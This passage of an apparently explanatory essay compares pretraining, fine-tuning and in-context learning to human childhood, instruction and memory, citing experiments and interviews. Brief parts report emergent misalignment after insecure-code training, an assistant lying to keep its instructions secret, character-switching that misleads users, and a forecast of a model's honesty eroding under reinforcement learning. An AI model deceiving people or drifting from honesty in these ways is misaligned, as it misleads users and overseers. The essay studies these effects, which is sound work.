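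Constantinescu and colleagues trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models from random weights on pairs of languages. Each language had 600 million tokens, and the models usually made six passes through them. They started with German or Finnish and moved to English to measure second-language learning, and reversed the order to measure forgetting. They compared the following schedules.

| Training order | Human counterpart | Result |
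|---|---|---|
| Both languages from the start | Bilingual from birth | Second language no better than when learned later, and often slightly worse |
| First language, then only the second | Emigrant who stops using the first language | Learns the second, forgets almost all of the first |
| First language, then both | Emigrant who keeps using the first language | Keeps the first; effect on the second depends on the type of model |
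| First language, then only the second, with a penalty on changing important weights | Emigrant with a less plastic brain | Keeps much of the first, learns the second much less well |

The models showed neither human pattern until the researchers added the penalty. Starting the second language late did not make it harder to learn, and long practice did not protect the first language. Even when the researchers extended training to 48 passes per language, the models lost much of the first language.

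The penalty comes from a method called elastic weight consolidation. In simplified form, the loss while learning the second language becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{2}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

where 𝓛₂ is the ordinary prediction loss on the second language, θᵢ is a weight and θᵢ* is its value at the end of first-language training. Fᵢ, known as the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on that weight. Moving a weight with an F of 10 costs ten times as much as moving one with an F of 1 by the same distance. The setting λ controls the overall strength of the penalty.

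With a high λ, the models kept their first language but learned almost nothing of the second, while with a low λ they learned the second and lost the first. The researchers chose a value in between that gave similar performance in both languages. This produces a broadly human pattern, but only because the researchers imposed it halfway through training.

One limitation is that the researchers restarted the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, when they switched languages. Developers usually do this when they fine-tune a model, but it may have made the models artificially plastic. The GPT-2 models also scored only about 75% on BLiMP, so arguably they never learned a language well enough for it to become fixed.

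Image networks give a different result. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a childhood cataract. They trained a network to classify small photographs, which they blurred for the first part of training by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained it on sharp images for another 160 passes, as many as a normal network received.

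If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was up to three times higher than normal. In a separate test, blurring the images for only 40 passes did the most damage when the blur began around pass 30 and little or none when it began late. In kittens, the damage from covering one eye for a short period depends in a similar way on when the eye is covered.

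Nobody had programmed the network to become less plastic. A shrinking learning rate can't explain the effect, because it also appeared when the rate stayed constant. It also appeared in several network designs, and *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) extends it to some of the simplest deep networks. In *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, Mohapatra (2026) gave small networks input that sharpened with age, as a baby's senses do, and a critical period for vision emerged there too.

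Some kinds of bad early training data do no lasting harm. When Achille and colleagues turned the early images upside down or shuffled their labels, the network recovered quickly. Pure noise did less damage than blur. Their explanation is that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but wrongly learns from blur that photographs contain no fine detail. They also found that blurred training concentrated the Fisher information in the last layer, and that after a certain point the network could no longer move it back to the layers that normally process detail.

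Early learning can therefore become fixed by itself, but only in some ways. Achille and colleagues showed that a bad start can limit what a network learns later, not that a good start protects what it has already learned. Constantinescu and colleagues tested for this protection and found it only when they deliberately reduced plasticity. Perhaps a first language also does less harm than blurred images because German text contains most of the structure that a model needs for English. Even the programming language Java, used as a "first language", prepared models for English grammar at least as well as most human languages did.

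The argument from human stability relies on early learning being protected from later change. In people, that protection may depend on a loss of plasticity that ordinary training does not reproduce.

### Knowing less, but more deeply

Sutskever objects to the childhood comparison because a child's knowledge differs in quality from a model's. He told Patel that a 15-year-old has received a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply somehow" and would not make the mistakes that AI systems make. He described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix one in a program, then brings back the first when told about the second.

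Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student. Patel suggested that pretraining might be the 10,000 hours of practice, which a model gets without extra training because the material is already somewhere in its data.

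Sutskever was talking about the models of 2025, and examples like the bug go out of date quickly. His underlying claim is easier to assess if "deeply" means being able to use knowledge reliably in unfamiliar cases. The BabyLM results support it in one area, since children learn to form questions from an amount of language on which small models perform at about chance.

In another test, *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained models from random weights on 88 billion tokens of text, filtered to cover only what American schools teach up to about age 11. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in-context learning and adding weights each improved the trained models' performance on primary-school material, but none made much difference to more advanced work.

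These models were trained on over a thousand times as many words as a five-year-old hears, yet their abilities extended little beyond the curriculum. But an 11-year-old also advances through a year of new lessons, which would correspond to more training on harder text, and the largest model had only 5 billion weights. The result is therefore better evidence about how far a model can go beyond its pretraining than about how it compares with a child.

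Sutskever thinks evolution may explain the difference for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because they already see so well. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. He concludes that people have a better way of learning rather than more built-in knowledge.

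This argument rules out inborn knowledge of algebra but not an inborn way of learning, which is what the comparison with evolution says people inherit. Sutskever himself suggests that evolution gave people emotions that tell them how well they are doing long before the final result. He mentions a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever is unsure whether pretraining can supply anything equivalent.

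### Amodei's intermediate position

In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei places pretraining between evolution and the learning that people do on the spot, rather than equating it with either childhood or evolution. He divides human adaptation into four timescales: evolution, long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reaction. He thinks the stages of a language model lie along the same range but fall between the human points, with in-context learning between long-term and short-term learning.

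His reasons are also problems for both simpler comparisons. Models need trillions of tokens, more than any person encounters in a lifetime. They also start from random weights, while a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular senses and muscles. Pretraining must therefore provide some of what people inherit as well as what they learn.

Amodei puts reinforcement learning in the same place as pretraining. He recalls that early language models trained on a narrow range of text generalised poorly, until OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers move from mathematics contests to a wider range of tasks. When Patel asked why companies build so many training tasks for particular software if models can learn so well from context, Amodei answered that the aim is enough variety for general abilities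 to emerge, rather than to teach every skill.

If pretraining is something between childhood and evolution, a model should need far more data than a child during pretraining but learn efficiently from context afterwards. The BabyLM models' weak in-context learning fits this. A network that starts with some useful structure should also need less text. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Beinborn, 2026) tested this by training networks on music, artificial grammars and simple computer-generated patterns before any language. These networks then predicted text better than networks that started with random weights, and their weights changed less during language training. But they did not consistently do better on tests of language, and the same amount of extra text would have helped more. If evolution gives children a head start with language, training on these materials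 doesn't reproduce much of it.

Placing pretraining between childhood and evolution removes most of the analogy's usefulness for predicting whether dispositions last. The language experiments suggest that survival depends on plasticity rather than on a process's place in the hierarchy. A model's first language disappeared after long training but survived when researchers penalised changes to the weights, though it came at the same point in the order of training both times. If survival depends on plasticity, dispositions from an intermediate process might not survive adult instruction, even if inborn tendencies and childhood character both do.

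Amodei's hierarchy puts reinforcement learning beside pretraining, which removes another part of the argument. The honest accountant's character took decades to form, while the sales course lasted a few days. If a model's honesty comes from pretraining and the later teaching is reinforcement learning, the hierarchy classes both as the same kind of process and so gives no reason to expect the earlier one to prevail.

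### Sutskever's denial

Sutskever goes further and doubts that pretraining has any human analogue. He accepts that it resembles both childhood and evolution in some ways and is meant to do what both do, but he thinks the differences are too large, above all in the amount of data. He also points out that it is hard to tell which parts of the data a model relies on. A model may make a mistake because its training text happened to contain too little on that subject.

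He still draws on facts about people, but now to show what kinds of learning are possible. He takes a teenager's ability to learn to drive quickly and reliably as proof that some method of learning allows it, not as evidence that present models use that method. The honest accountant would likewise show that a learner can take in new techniques without losing its character, but would leave open whether pretraining and fine-tuning produce such a learner.

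## Is fine-tuning like raising a child, instructing an adult or choosing a character?

An accountant might get her honesty from her upbringing and her sales technique from a course. Fine-tuning resembles both, because developers use the same methods to make a model honest and to teach it to sell. People have compared fine-tuning to upbringing, to adult instruction and to the way sleep turns the day's events into lasting memories. They have also compared it to choosing a character in a story, which doesn't treat the network as a person.

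### Upbringing

A base model can continue a liar's text as readily as an honest person's, so it has no settled character. Post-training gives it one, partly by rewarding some answers and discouraging others, much as parents do. Post-training is also when the model first acts rather than observes. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) points out that models see countless conversations in pretraining but don't take part in any until afterwards.

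However, they don't think this amounts to an upbringing. They argue that developers add values too late, after the model has formed most of its patterns of reasoning, and compare the result to "putting lipstick on a pig". In human terms, they treat current post-training as correcting an adult who grew up without any moral education. Their evidence is that users can easily trick leading models into breaking their rules, and that well-meant fine-tuning can make a model misbehave.

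Aydin and colleagues propose moving the upbringing into pretraining. Developers would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I". The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would be presented as something the narrator sits down to read. A kind grandfather might teach the narrator about both forestry and caring for the land. Training would progress from simple definitions of honesty to hard dilemmas in journalism or medicine. Because the model would learn everything through the same narrator, they expect its skills and values to become hard to separate.

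The paper includes no experiment, and the research on childhood gives some reason for doubt. Constantinescu and colleagues' models lost the language they had learned first, and BabyLM entrants gained little from putting simple sentences before complex ones. Tying values to skills is more promising. If the same weights supported a model's honesty and its accounting, training that damaged the honesty would also damage the accounting, and gradient descent would work against this whenever the new data required accounting. There is also some evidence that early text matters. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse.

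Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that relying on human analogies is risky, but note that humans are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has taught values. They also accept that a model with ingrained values may be harder to adapt to new products. Awkwardly, their plan has an existing assistant rewrite the training text, so the new model would learn its values from a model that acquired them late in training. They reply that values acquired this way are reliable enough when nobody is trying to subvert them.

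The main problem with comparing post-training to upbringing is that the two happen at different stages of learning. Children learn not to lie long before they learn tax law, whereas a model has already been trained on text about tax law, fraud and many kinds of liar before post-training begins.

### Adult instruction and practice

If a broad education comes first, post-training looks more like job training. In Sutskever's example of two programming students, the hours of practice correspond to fine-tuning. He told Patel that developers gather every competition problem they can, create variations on them and train the model on all of it. The model becomes an excellent competitor, like the student who practised for 10,000 hours, but he sees no reason to expect the benefits of such heavy preparation to carry over to other work.

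Developers have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and Sutskever suspects they often take inspiration from the tests they want their models to do well on. He thinks this may explain why models do better on tests than their usefulness would suggest. He also wonders whether reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded.

Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours of practice. Sutskever replied that such students have "it", a quality he remembered in someone he studied with. The analogy is therefore incomplete, because no stage of training corresponds to whatever made that student better.

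If fine-tuning is like instructing an adult, we would expect it to add skills and leave character mostly alone, as the sales course did. This comparison fits later fine-tuning on a narrow task better than post-training, because an adult who signs up for a course can already follow instructions, whereas a base model such as Command R's has to learn that habit in post-training.

Reinforcement learning also differs from how adults practise. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer, which earns a reward of 1. In the formula from *DeepSeek-R1*, the average reward is 0.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the advantages are

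$$A_{\text{right}}=\frac{1-0.03}{0.17}\approx 5.7 \qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-0.03}{0.17}\approx -0.18$$

Every token in a successful attempt gets the same advantage of 5.7, even if the model spent half of the attempt on a mistaken approach before finding the right one. In *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy described this to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw". He said a person wouldn't make hundreds of attempts, and would review which steps had worked. He thinks people use reinforcement learning mainly for simple physical skills and hardly at all for solving problems.

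### Memory consolidation

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) compare fine-tuning to memory consolidation, in which the brain replays recent episodes during sleep and gradually trains the neocortex, its outer part, on them. In their account of how people follow social norms, they model each person as a language model with a separate memory. The weights correspond to the neocortex, which learns slowly, and in-context learning corresponds to the hippocampus and working memory, which take in new events quickly.

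In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple, she will probably eat the banana. This memory works like text in a model's context, because it affects her only when she retrieves it. If she sees an apple and a plate instead, she needs no reminder that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is in her "weights". Repeated experience can move a pattern of behaviour from memory into the weights, so that she follows it automatically, but a rare exception is better left in memory.

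This comparison helps explain why prompts and fine-tuning can produce the same behaviour. A company can include "reply in French" in every prompt, or fine-tune the model until the instruction is unnecessary. But Leibo and colleagues use language models to explain people, and don't test what fine-tuning does to a model's earlier dispositions. They assume that a person's network forms mostly in early childhood and changes slowly in adulthood, and leave open how best to train it.

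Karpathy describes his day as a context window that fills up while he is awake, and says that some of it passes into the weights of his brain when he sleeps. He thinks language models have no equivalent of this process. To imitate it, he suggests, a model would need to analyse what had happened, generate training data from it and store the result, perhaps in a small set of extra weights for each user.

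The disagreement is partly about which aspect of consolidation matters. Leibo and colleagues focus on the mechanism, and fine-tuning does move information into slowly changing connections. Karpathy focuses on the source of the information, and developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations and exercises they have chosen rather than on its recent activity. Reinforcement learning comes closest to consolidation in this respect because it uses the model's own attempts, but someone else still sets the tasks and rewards.

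Where the learning material comes from also affects whether dispositions last. An honest accountant mostly acts honestly, so her brain mostly replays honest conduct. But whoever fine-tunes a model chooses its examples, and can give it a million examples of fraud regardless of how it behaved before.

### Choosing a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call their account the persona selection model. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue this story well, a network needs to represent what each of them knows and wants. During pretraining on a huge body of text, it learns to simulate an enormous range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems.

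Developers then give the network a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". A base model can already write the Assistant's lines, but the text leaves open whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. In effect, the network has a probability for each kind of character. Post-training changes these probabilities, because each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues describe this in words, and we can write it as Bayes' rule. For a character c, an input x and a training answer y,

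$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'}P(y\mid x,c')\,P(c')}$$

P(c) is the character's probability before the example, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that this character would respond to x with y. The denominator adds up the product of these two probabilities for every character, so that the new probabilities total 1.

Suppose there are only two possible characters, a candid adviser with a probability of 30% and a flatterer with 70%. A user shares a weak business plan, and the training answer points out its biggest flaw. The candid adviser would do this 60% of the time and the flatterer 10% of the time. After this example, the probability of the candid adviser is

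$$\frac{0.6\times0.3}{0.6\times0.3+0.1\times0.7}=0.72$$

Suppose the candid adviser admits its own mistakes 90% of the time and the flatterer 20% of the time. The table shows the effect of more examples like the first.

| Training examples | Candid adviser | Flatterer | Chance that the assistant admits a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 41% |
| 1 | 72% | 28% | 70% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 86% |
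| 3 | 99% | 1% | 89% |

The assistant became more likely to admit a mistake, even though none of the examples involved doing so, because the examples changed which character it probably was. If the candid adviser had started with a probability of one in a thousand, it would have taken seven examples to raise that probability above 99%. An example that both characters would answer identically, such as a question about the capital of France, would not have changed the probabilities.

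Marks and colleagues therefore recommend that developers ask what sort of person would give a training answer, as well as whether it is the answer they want. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions secret. The developer could train it to say either that it has no instructions or that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

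Some surprising experiments fit this account. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. Marks and colleagues report that it then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no demonstrations of this.

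Gradient descent doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post suggested that fine-tuning could approximate it with the right settings, but that developers usually choose settings that give each new document more weight than a pretraining document. With those settings, the probabilities in the table might move even faster.

Another commenter objected that the account can explain almost any result after the fact. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes become malicious in general, and Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that such code is evidence of a malicious author. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are just careless, so the account could equally have been used to predict that the model would stay benign. A co-author replied that the code in the experiment looked deliberately harmful. The commenter disputed this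 but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

Careless programmers may be far more common than malicious ones, but by Bayes' rule, each example shifts the odds toward a malicious author if malicious programmers are more likely to write this particular code. If both are equally likely to write it, no number of examples will distinguish them. The persona selection model gives no firm prediction without some estimate of these probabilities, and it would be more convincing if researchers published their estimates before running the experiment.

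### Psychology for the character

Marks and colleagues apply human psychology to the Assistant and not to the network that simulates it, just as we can ask what Hamlet believes without thinking that the printed play believes anything. They use this distinction to explain odd behaviour, such as when a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. This claim makes no sense for a network, but it is a reasonable guess about what a human shopkeeper might say.

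They also use it to explain errors that few people would make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A novelist who is bad at arithmetic may write a character who is a brilliant mathematician but gives the wrong answer. Similarly, the network may be simulating a competent assistant badly.

The honest accountant stays honest because people usually do, and a network could learn this pattern from the many descriptions of people in its training text. It could then simulate an assistant who also stays honest when she learns to sell. But if the new training examples fit a dishonest salesman better, the update makes the network more likely to simulate him instead.

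### Evidence from inside the network

Post-training seems to reuse much of the base model's internal workings rather than create the Assistant from scratch. Researchers can check this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler parts called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work after post-training. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, a feature for inner conflict is active both when the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and when the text is a story about someone else facing one.

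When researchers strengthened the model's features for sycophancy or secrecy, the assistant became sycophantic or secretive. Other researchers found that prompting and fine-tuning change the same internal patterns when they produce a trait such as "evil". This supports the idea that prompts and fine-tuning both provide evidence about a character.

Lu and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. Characters who are helpful human professionals are close to the Assistant's end. The direction already exists in the base model, so post-training seems to set the model's position along it. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant's end makes the model respond as if it were not an AI assistant, and emotional conversations can also cause some drift that way.

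Some features come from post-training rather than pretraining. In one study, by Minder and colleagues, just under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. The share is small, but refusing harmful requests is an important part of an assistant's character. Marks and colleagues add that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would exaggerate how much post-training reuses existing features.

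### Is there anything besides the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. On what they call the operating system view, the network only simulates characters, and any goals belong to those characters. At the other extreme is the view that the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. If so, we could understand the Assistant and still know little about what the system might do in an extreme situation.

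They also describe an intermediate case, in which a simple mechanism switches between characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the assistant to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could simulate an Alice who lies, or switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads the user even though neither character is dishonest.

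A test by Marks and colleagues shows that post-training can affect more than what the Assistant says. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin toss, where heads meant the assistant would get a probability problem and tails meant it would get a request to help poison a city's water. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each side about 50%. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into its predictions about other text. Marks and colleagues don't think the test shows which explanation is right.

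### The growing share of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning used to be a tiny part of training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million processor hours used to train the model. Those 5,000 hours don't appear to include the processor time used for DeepSeek's R1 models, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning during post-training.

By contrast, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding model whose post-training used more computing power than the pretraining of its base model. Cursor, which makes programming software, had increased reinforcement learning twentyfold since the previous version. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that, in much smaller models, the best share of computing power for reinforcement learning rises with size, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights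 to 28% for one with 680 million.

The last column below imagines that everything before post-training took as long as a 20-year childhood.

| Model | Share of training spent on post-training | Equivalent after a 20-year childhood |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% of processor time | 13 days |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 16% of days, including repeated runs | Almost 4 years |
| Small models, at the estimated best split | 20–28% of computing power, for reinforcement learning | 5 to 8 years |
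| Composer 1.5 | More than 50% of computing power | More than 20 years |

Computing power is a poor guide to how much training changes a model. Sutskever had heard that developers now use more of it for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but pointed out that each long attempt takes a lot of computing power and teaches the model relatively little. Later training still clearly matters a great deal. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months the improvements came from post-training alone.

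None of the four comparisons fits large-scale reinforcement learning well. Post-training is now long enough to be compared to an upbringing, but an upbringing made up of 20 years of programming exercises would be strange. The length of post-training also weakens Aydin and colleagues' case for concentrating on pretraining, because they assume that models acquire the overwhelming majority of their reasoning there. Length is also the problem with the comparison to adult instruction. We can expect an accountant to keep her character through a short sales course, but 20 years in a ruthless sales team might change her. Sleep consolidates experiences a person has already had, while large-scale reinforcement learning also has to create the experiences.

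The persona selection model has a different problem. In the example above, three training answers were enough to make the candid adviser 99% likely. Real post-training has many more characters to distinguish, but choosing among them is still unlikely to take up most of a very long run of reinforcement learning. The rest of the run must be teaching new abilities, altering the chosen character or building something that isn't a character at all. Marks and colleagues take the last possibility seriously because networks starting from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without any human characters to imitate. They expect larger-scale post-training to create more opportunities for this, but their impression is that the persona selection model predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *I’m Bearish On Personas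 For ASI Safety* is more sceptical and describes persona theory as incomplete even for present models.

A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post expects reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually rather than replace it. The commenter quotes the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast in which a model starts out with an honest identity. Training then rewards it for completing tasks, and its idea of honesty narrows until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. A reply compares the possible result to mammals' forelimbs, which share an ancestral structure but have become very different from it. An assistant that changed this much might no longer resemble anyone in the pretraining text, and human psychology would then be a poor guide even to the character.

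## Is in-context learning like a lifetime of learning or like short-term memory?

In-context learning can change a model's behaviour as much as fine-tuning can, but only until the context ends. Some people compare it to a lifetime of learning, and others to short-term memory. How it works inside the network gives some support to both comparisons.

### How a model uses its context

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention. In each layer, a transformer turns every token into a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. A unit called an attention head compares the current token's query q with the key k of each token so far, and uses the results to mix their values v:

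$$a_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j}}\qquad\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

The product q · kᵢ is large when the query and the key match well. The formula for aᵢ, known as softmax, turns these products into shares that add up to 1. If two tokens have products of 2 and 0, their shares are 88% and 12%, so the output is mostly the first token's value.

The model uses its weights to calculate keys and values from the text, then stores them in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Because the keys and values depend on the text, a network with fixed weights can behave very differently after different inputs.

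If a story introduces a character named Ilse Varga and "Ilse" comes up again, an attention head called an induction head attends to the token that followed "Ilse" last time and makes "Varga" more probable, even if that name never appeared in the training text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argues that these heads also play a major part in in-context learning that goes beyond literal copying. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), the 2022 study found that induction heads appear abruptly early in training and that removing them eliminates most in-context learning.

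Researchers can count induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice in a row, because the model can predict the repeat only by copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights had 13 to 15 of these heads. Models with a purpose-built copying component had only 4 and copied better. So engineers can design at least this part of in-context learning by hand, as Byrnes expected of learning algorithms in general. Without such a component, models usually have to learn it through gradient descent.

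### Gradient descent without changing the weights

Copying can't explain how a model continues a numerical pattern it has never seen. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) offers one possible explanation. It shows that a single attention layer, simplified by leaving out softmax, can carry out a step of gradient descent on linear regression (fitting a straight line to data). Without softmax, each match q · kᵢ multiplies its value directly.

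Suppose the context gives the price of 1 kg of apples as €2 and of 2 kg as €4, and asks for the price of 3 kg. A linear model predicts a price of y = wx for x kilograms. If w starts at 0 and the loss is half the average squared error, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.3 gives

$$w=\frac{0.3}{2}\,(2\cdot 1+4\cdot 2)=1.5$$

The model then predicts 1.5 × 3 = €4.50. An attention layer can reach the same answer without calculating w. The quantities 1 and 2 serve as keys, the prices €2 and €4 as values, and the new quantity 3 as the query:

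$$\frac{0.3}{2}\,\big[(3\cdot 1)\cdot 2+(3\cdot 2)\cdot 4\big]=0.15\times 30=4.5$$

Both calculations multiply the same numbers in a different order. The factor of 0.15 comes from the layer's weights, so the network acquires its learning rate during training.

The layer also adjusts the examples. It subtracts the predicted prices, €1.50 and €3, from the real ones, which leaves errors of €0.50 and €1. A second layer can then do the same calculation with these errors as its values:

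$$0.15\,\big[(3\cdot 1)\cdot 0.5+(3\cdot 2)\cdot 1\big]=1.125$$

This raises the prediction to about €5.63, which is closer to the correct €6 and exactly what a second step of gradient descent would give. The network's weights stay the same throughout.

Training alone can produce this solution. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on a stream of random regression problems, it performed identically to one step of gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that such a layer reaches its lowest possible loss on linear regression data when it carries out exactly one step.

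Real language models use softmax, have many other parts and mostly deal with words, so this result may cover only a small part of what they do, as Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives evidence of more than one mechanism. They trained transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Depending partly on how many chains the training data included, the network either memorised them or learned a method that generalised, using different internal circuits for each. Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from its examples or recognised one from pretraining. In these much simpler networks, the answer depends partly on the variety of the training data.

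### The case for a lifetime

Buckman treats in-context learning as the counterpart of all human learning because it is fast, it comes from a much slower process, and what the model has learned disappears when the context ends, as a person's knowledge does at death.

Patel put a similar argument to Karpathy. He said that gradient descent produces in-context learning but in-context learning is not itself gradient descent, just as evolution shaped human learning but people learn by some other process. Karpathy disagreed about in-context learning, which he thought might run a small gradient descent loop inside the network's layers, and mentioned work on linear regression like the example above. If he is right, in-context learning resembles training more than human learning resembles evolution. But this doesn't tell us what in-context learning corresponds to in a person, because the result of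 the loop still disappears with the context.

The slow outer process can also be learning within a person's lifetime rather than evolution. In Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick points out that people take a while to figure out their first board game, but by their hundredth they pick up the rules quickly. Picking up a new game's rules would correspond to in-context learning, and years of playing games to pretraining.

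The most direct test of the lifetime comparison uses a theory from biology. Water fleas grow a protective helmet and tail spine if they detect chemicals from predators, while fleas with the same genes that don't detect them grow neither. Biologists call this response to the environment plasticity. Evolution should favour plasticity when the environment changes often and gives reliable cues, and fixed traits when the environment is stable. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) tested whether the same is true of small transformers, treating the weights as genes and in-context learning as plasticity.

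In one of their tasks, each of 1,623 handwritten characters had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The model saw two labelled characters, then another image of one of them, and had to give its label. It could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. The researchers varied how often the hidden labels changed during training and how often the labels in the context were correct. They then tested the model on contexts that conflicted with the current hidden labels, and calculated a score:

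$$S=\frac{E_{\text{weights}}}{E_{\text{context}}+E_{\text{weights}}}$$

E_context is the model's error if we count the context's label as correct, and E_weights is its error if we count the hidden label as correct. If these errors are 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.9, so the model relies mostly on the context.

The results largely matched the theory. Models relied on the context when the hidden labels changed often and the context was reliable, and relied more on their weights as the labels became stable. A second task, predicting points on a wave, showed the same pattern. By this logic, a language model should store the capital of France in its weights, because it is the same in almost every document, and take the name of a story's heroine from the context.

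When the labels never changed, some models relied on the context early in training and gradually came to rely on their weights instead. Conrad Waddington found a similar pattern in fruit flies. He exposed pupae to heat, which gave some of them unusual wings, and bred only from those. Eventually the unusual wings appeared without the heat.

If the context was always correct, the models kept using it even when the hidden labels never changed. This is a clear departure from biology, where plasticity has drawbacks for an animal and selection should remove it in a stable environment. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the context may have almost no drawbacks for a transformer, or that memorising 1,623 labels may be too hard. The difficulty of memorising clearly mattered. With only 100 characters, models memorised the labels first and switched to the context later.

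Ku and colleagues compare only what the two systems achieve, and don't claim that weights work like genes. The same trade-off also appears in people learning a task. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) studied 530 people. Each trial showed a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers, with one of the pictures repeated in the centre. The right answer was always the number three steps clockwise from the matching picture. Participants weren't told this rule, but they could either work it out or memorise a number for each picture.

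| Training | New pictures, which require the rule | Familiar pictures, which require memory |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common | 86% | 7% |
| A few pictures dominate | 17% | 97% |

Small transformers showed almost the same pattern, but people benefited from seeing varied examples early in training and transformers did not. Variety made people more likely to use the context within a single experiment, so Ku and colleagues' results don't show that in-context learning corresponds to a lifetime of learning rather than to something much shorter.

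### The case for short-term memory

Karpathy compares the context to working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use, because a model can access its context easily. He calls the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection", like that of something a person read a year ago. A model asked about a book will often give a roughly correct answer from its weights, but a much better one if the relevant chapter is in its context. Similarly, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

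Working memory and in-context learning have a similar physical basis too. Researchers think working memory depends on neurons staying active, much as in-context learning depends on activations. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, tested whether the two also behave alike.

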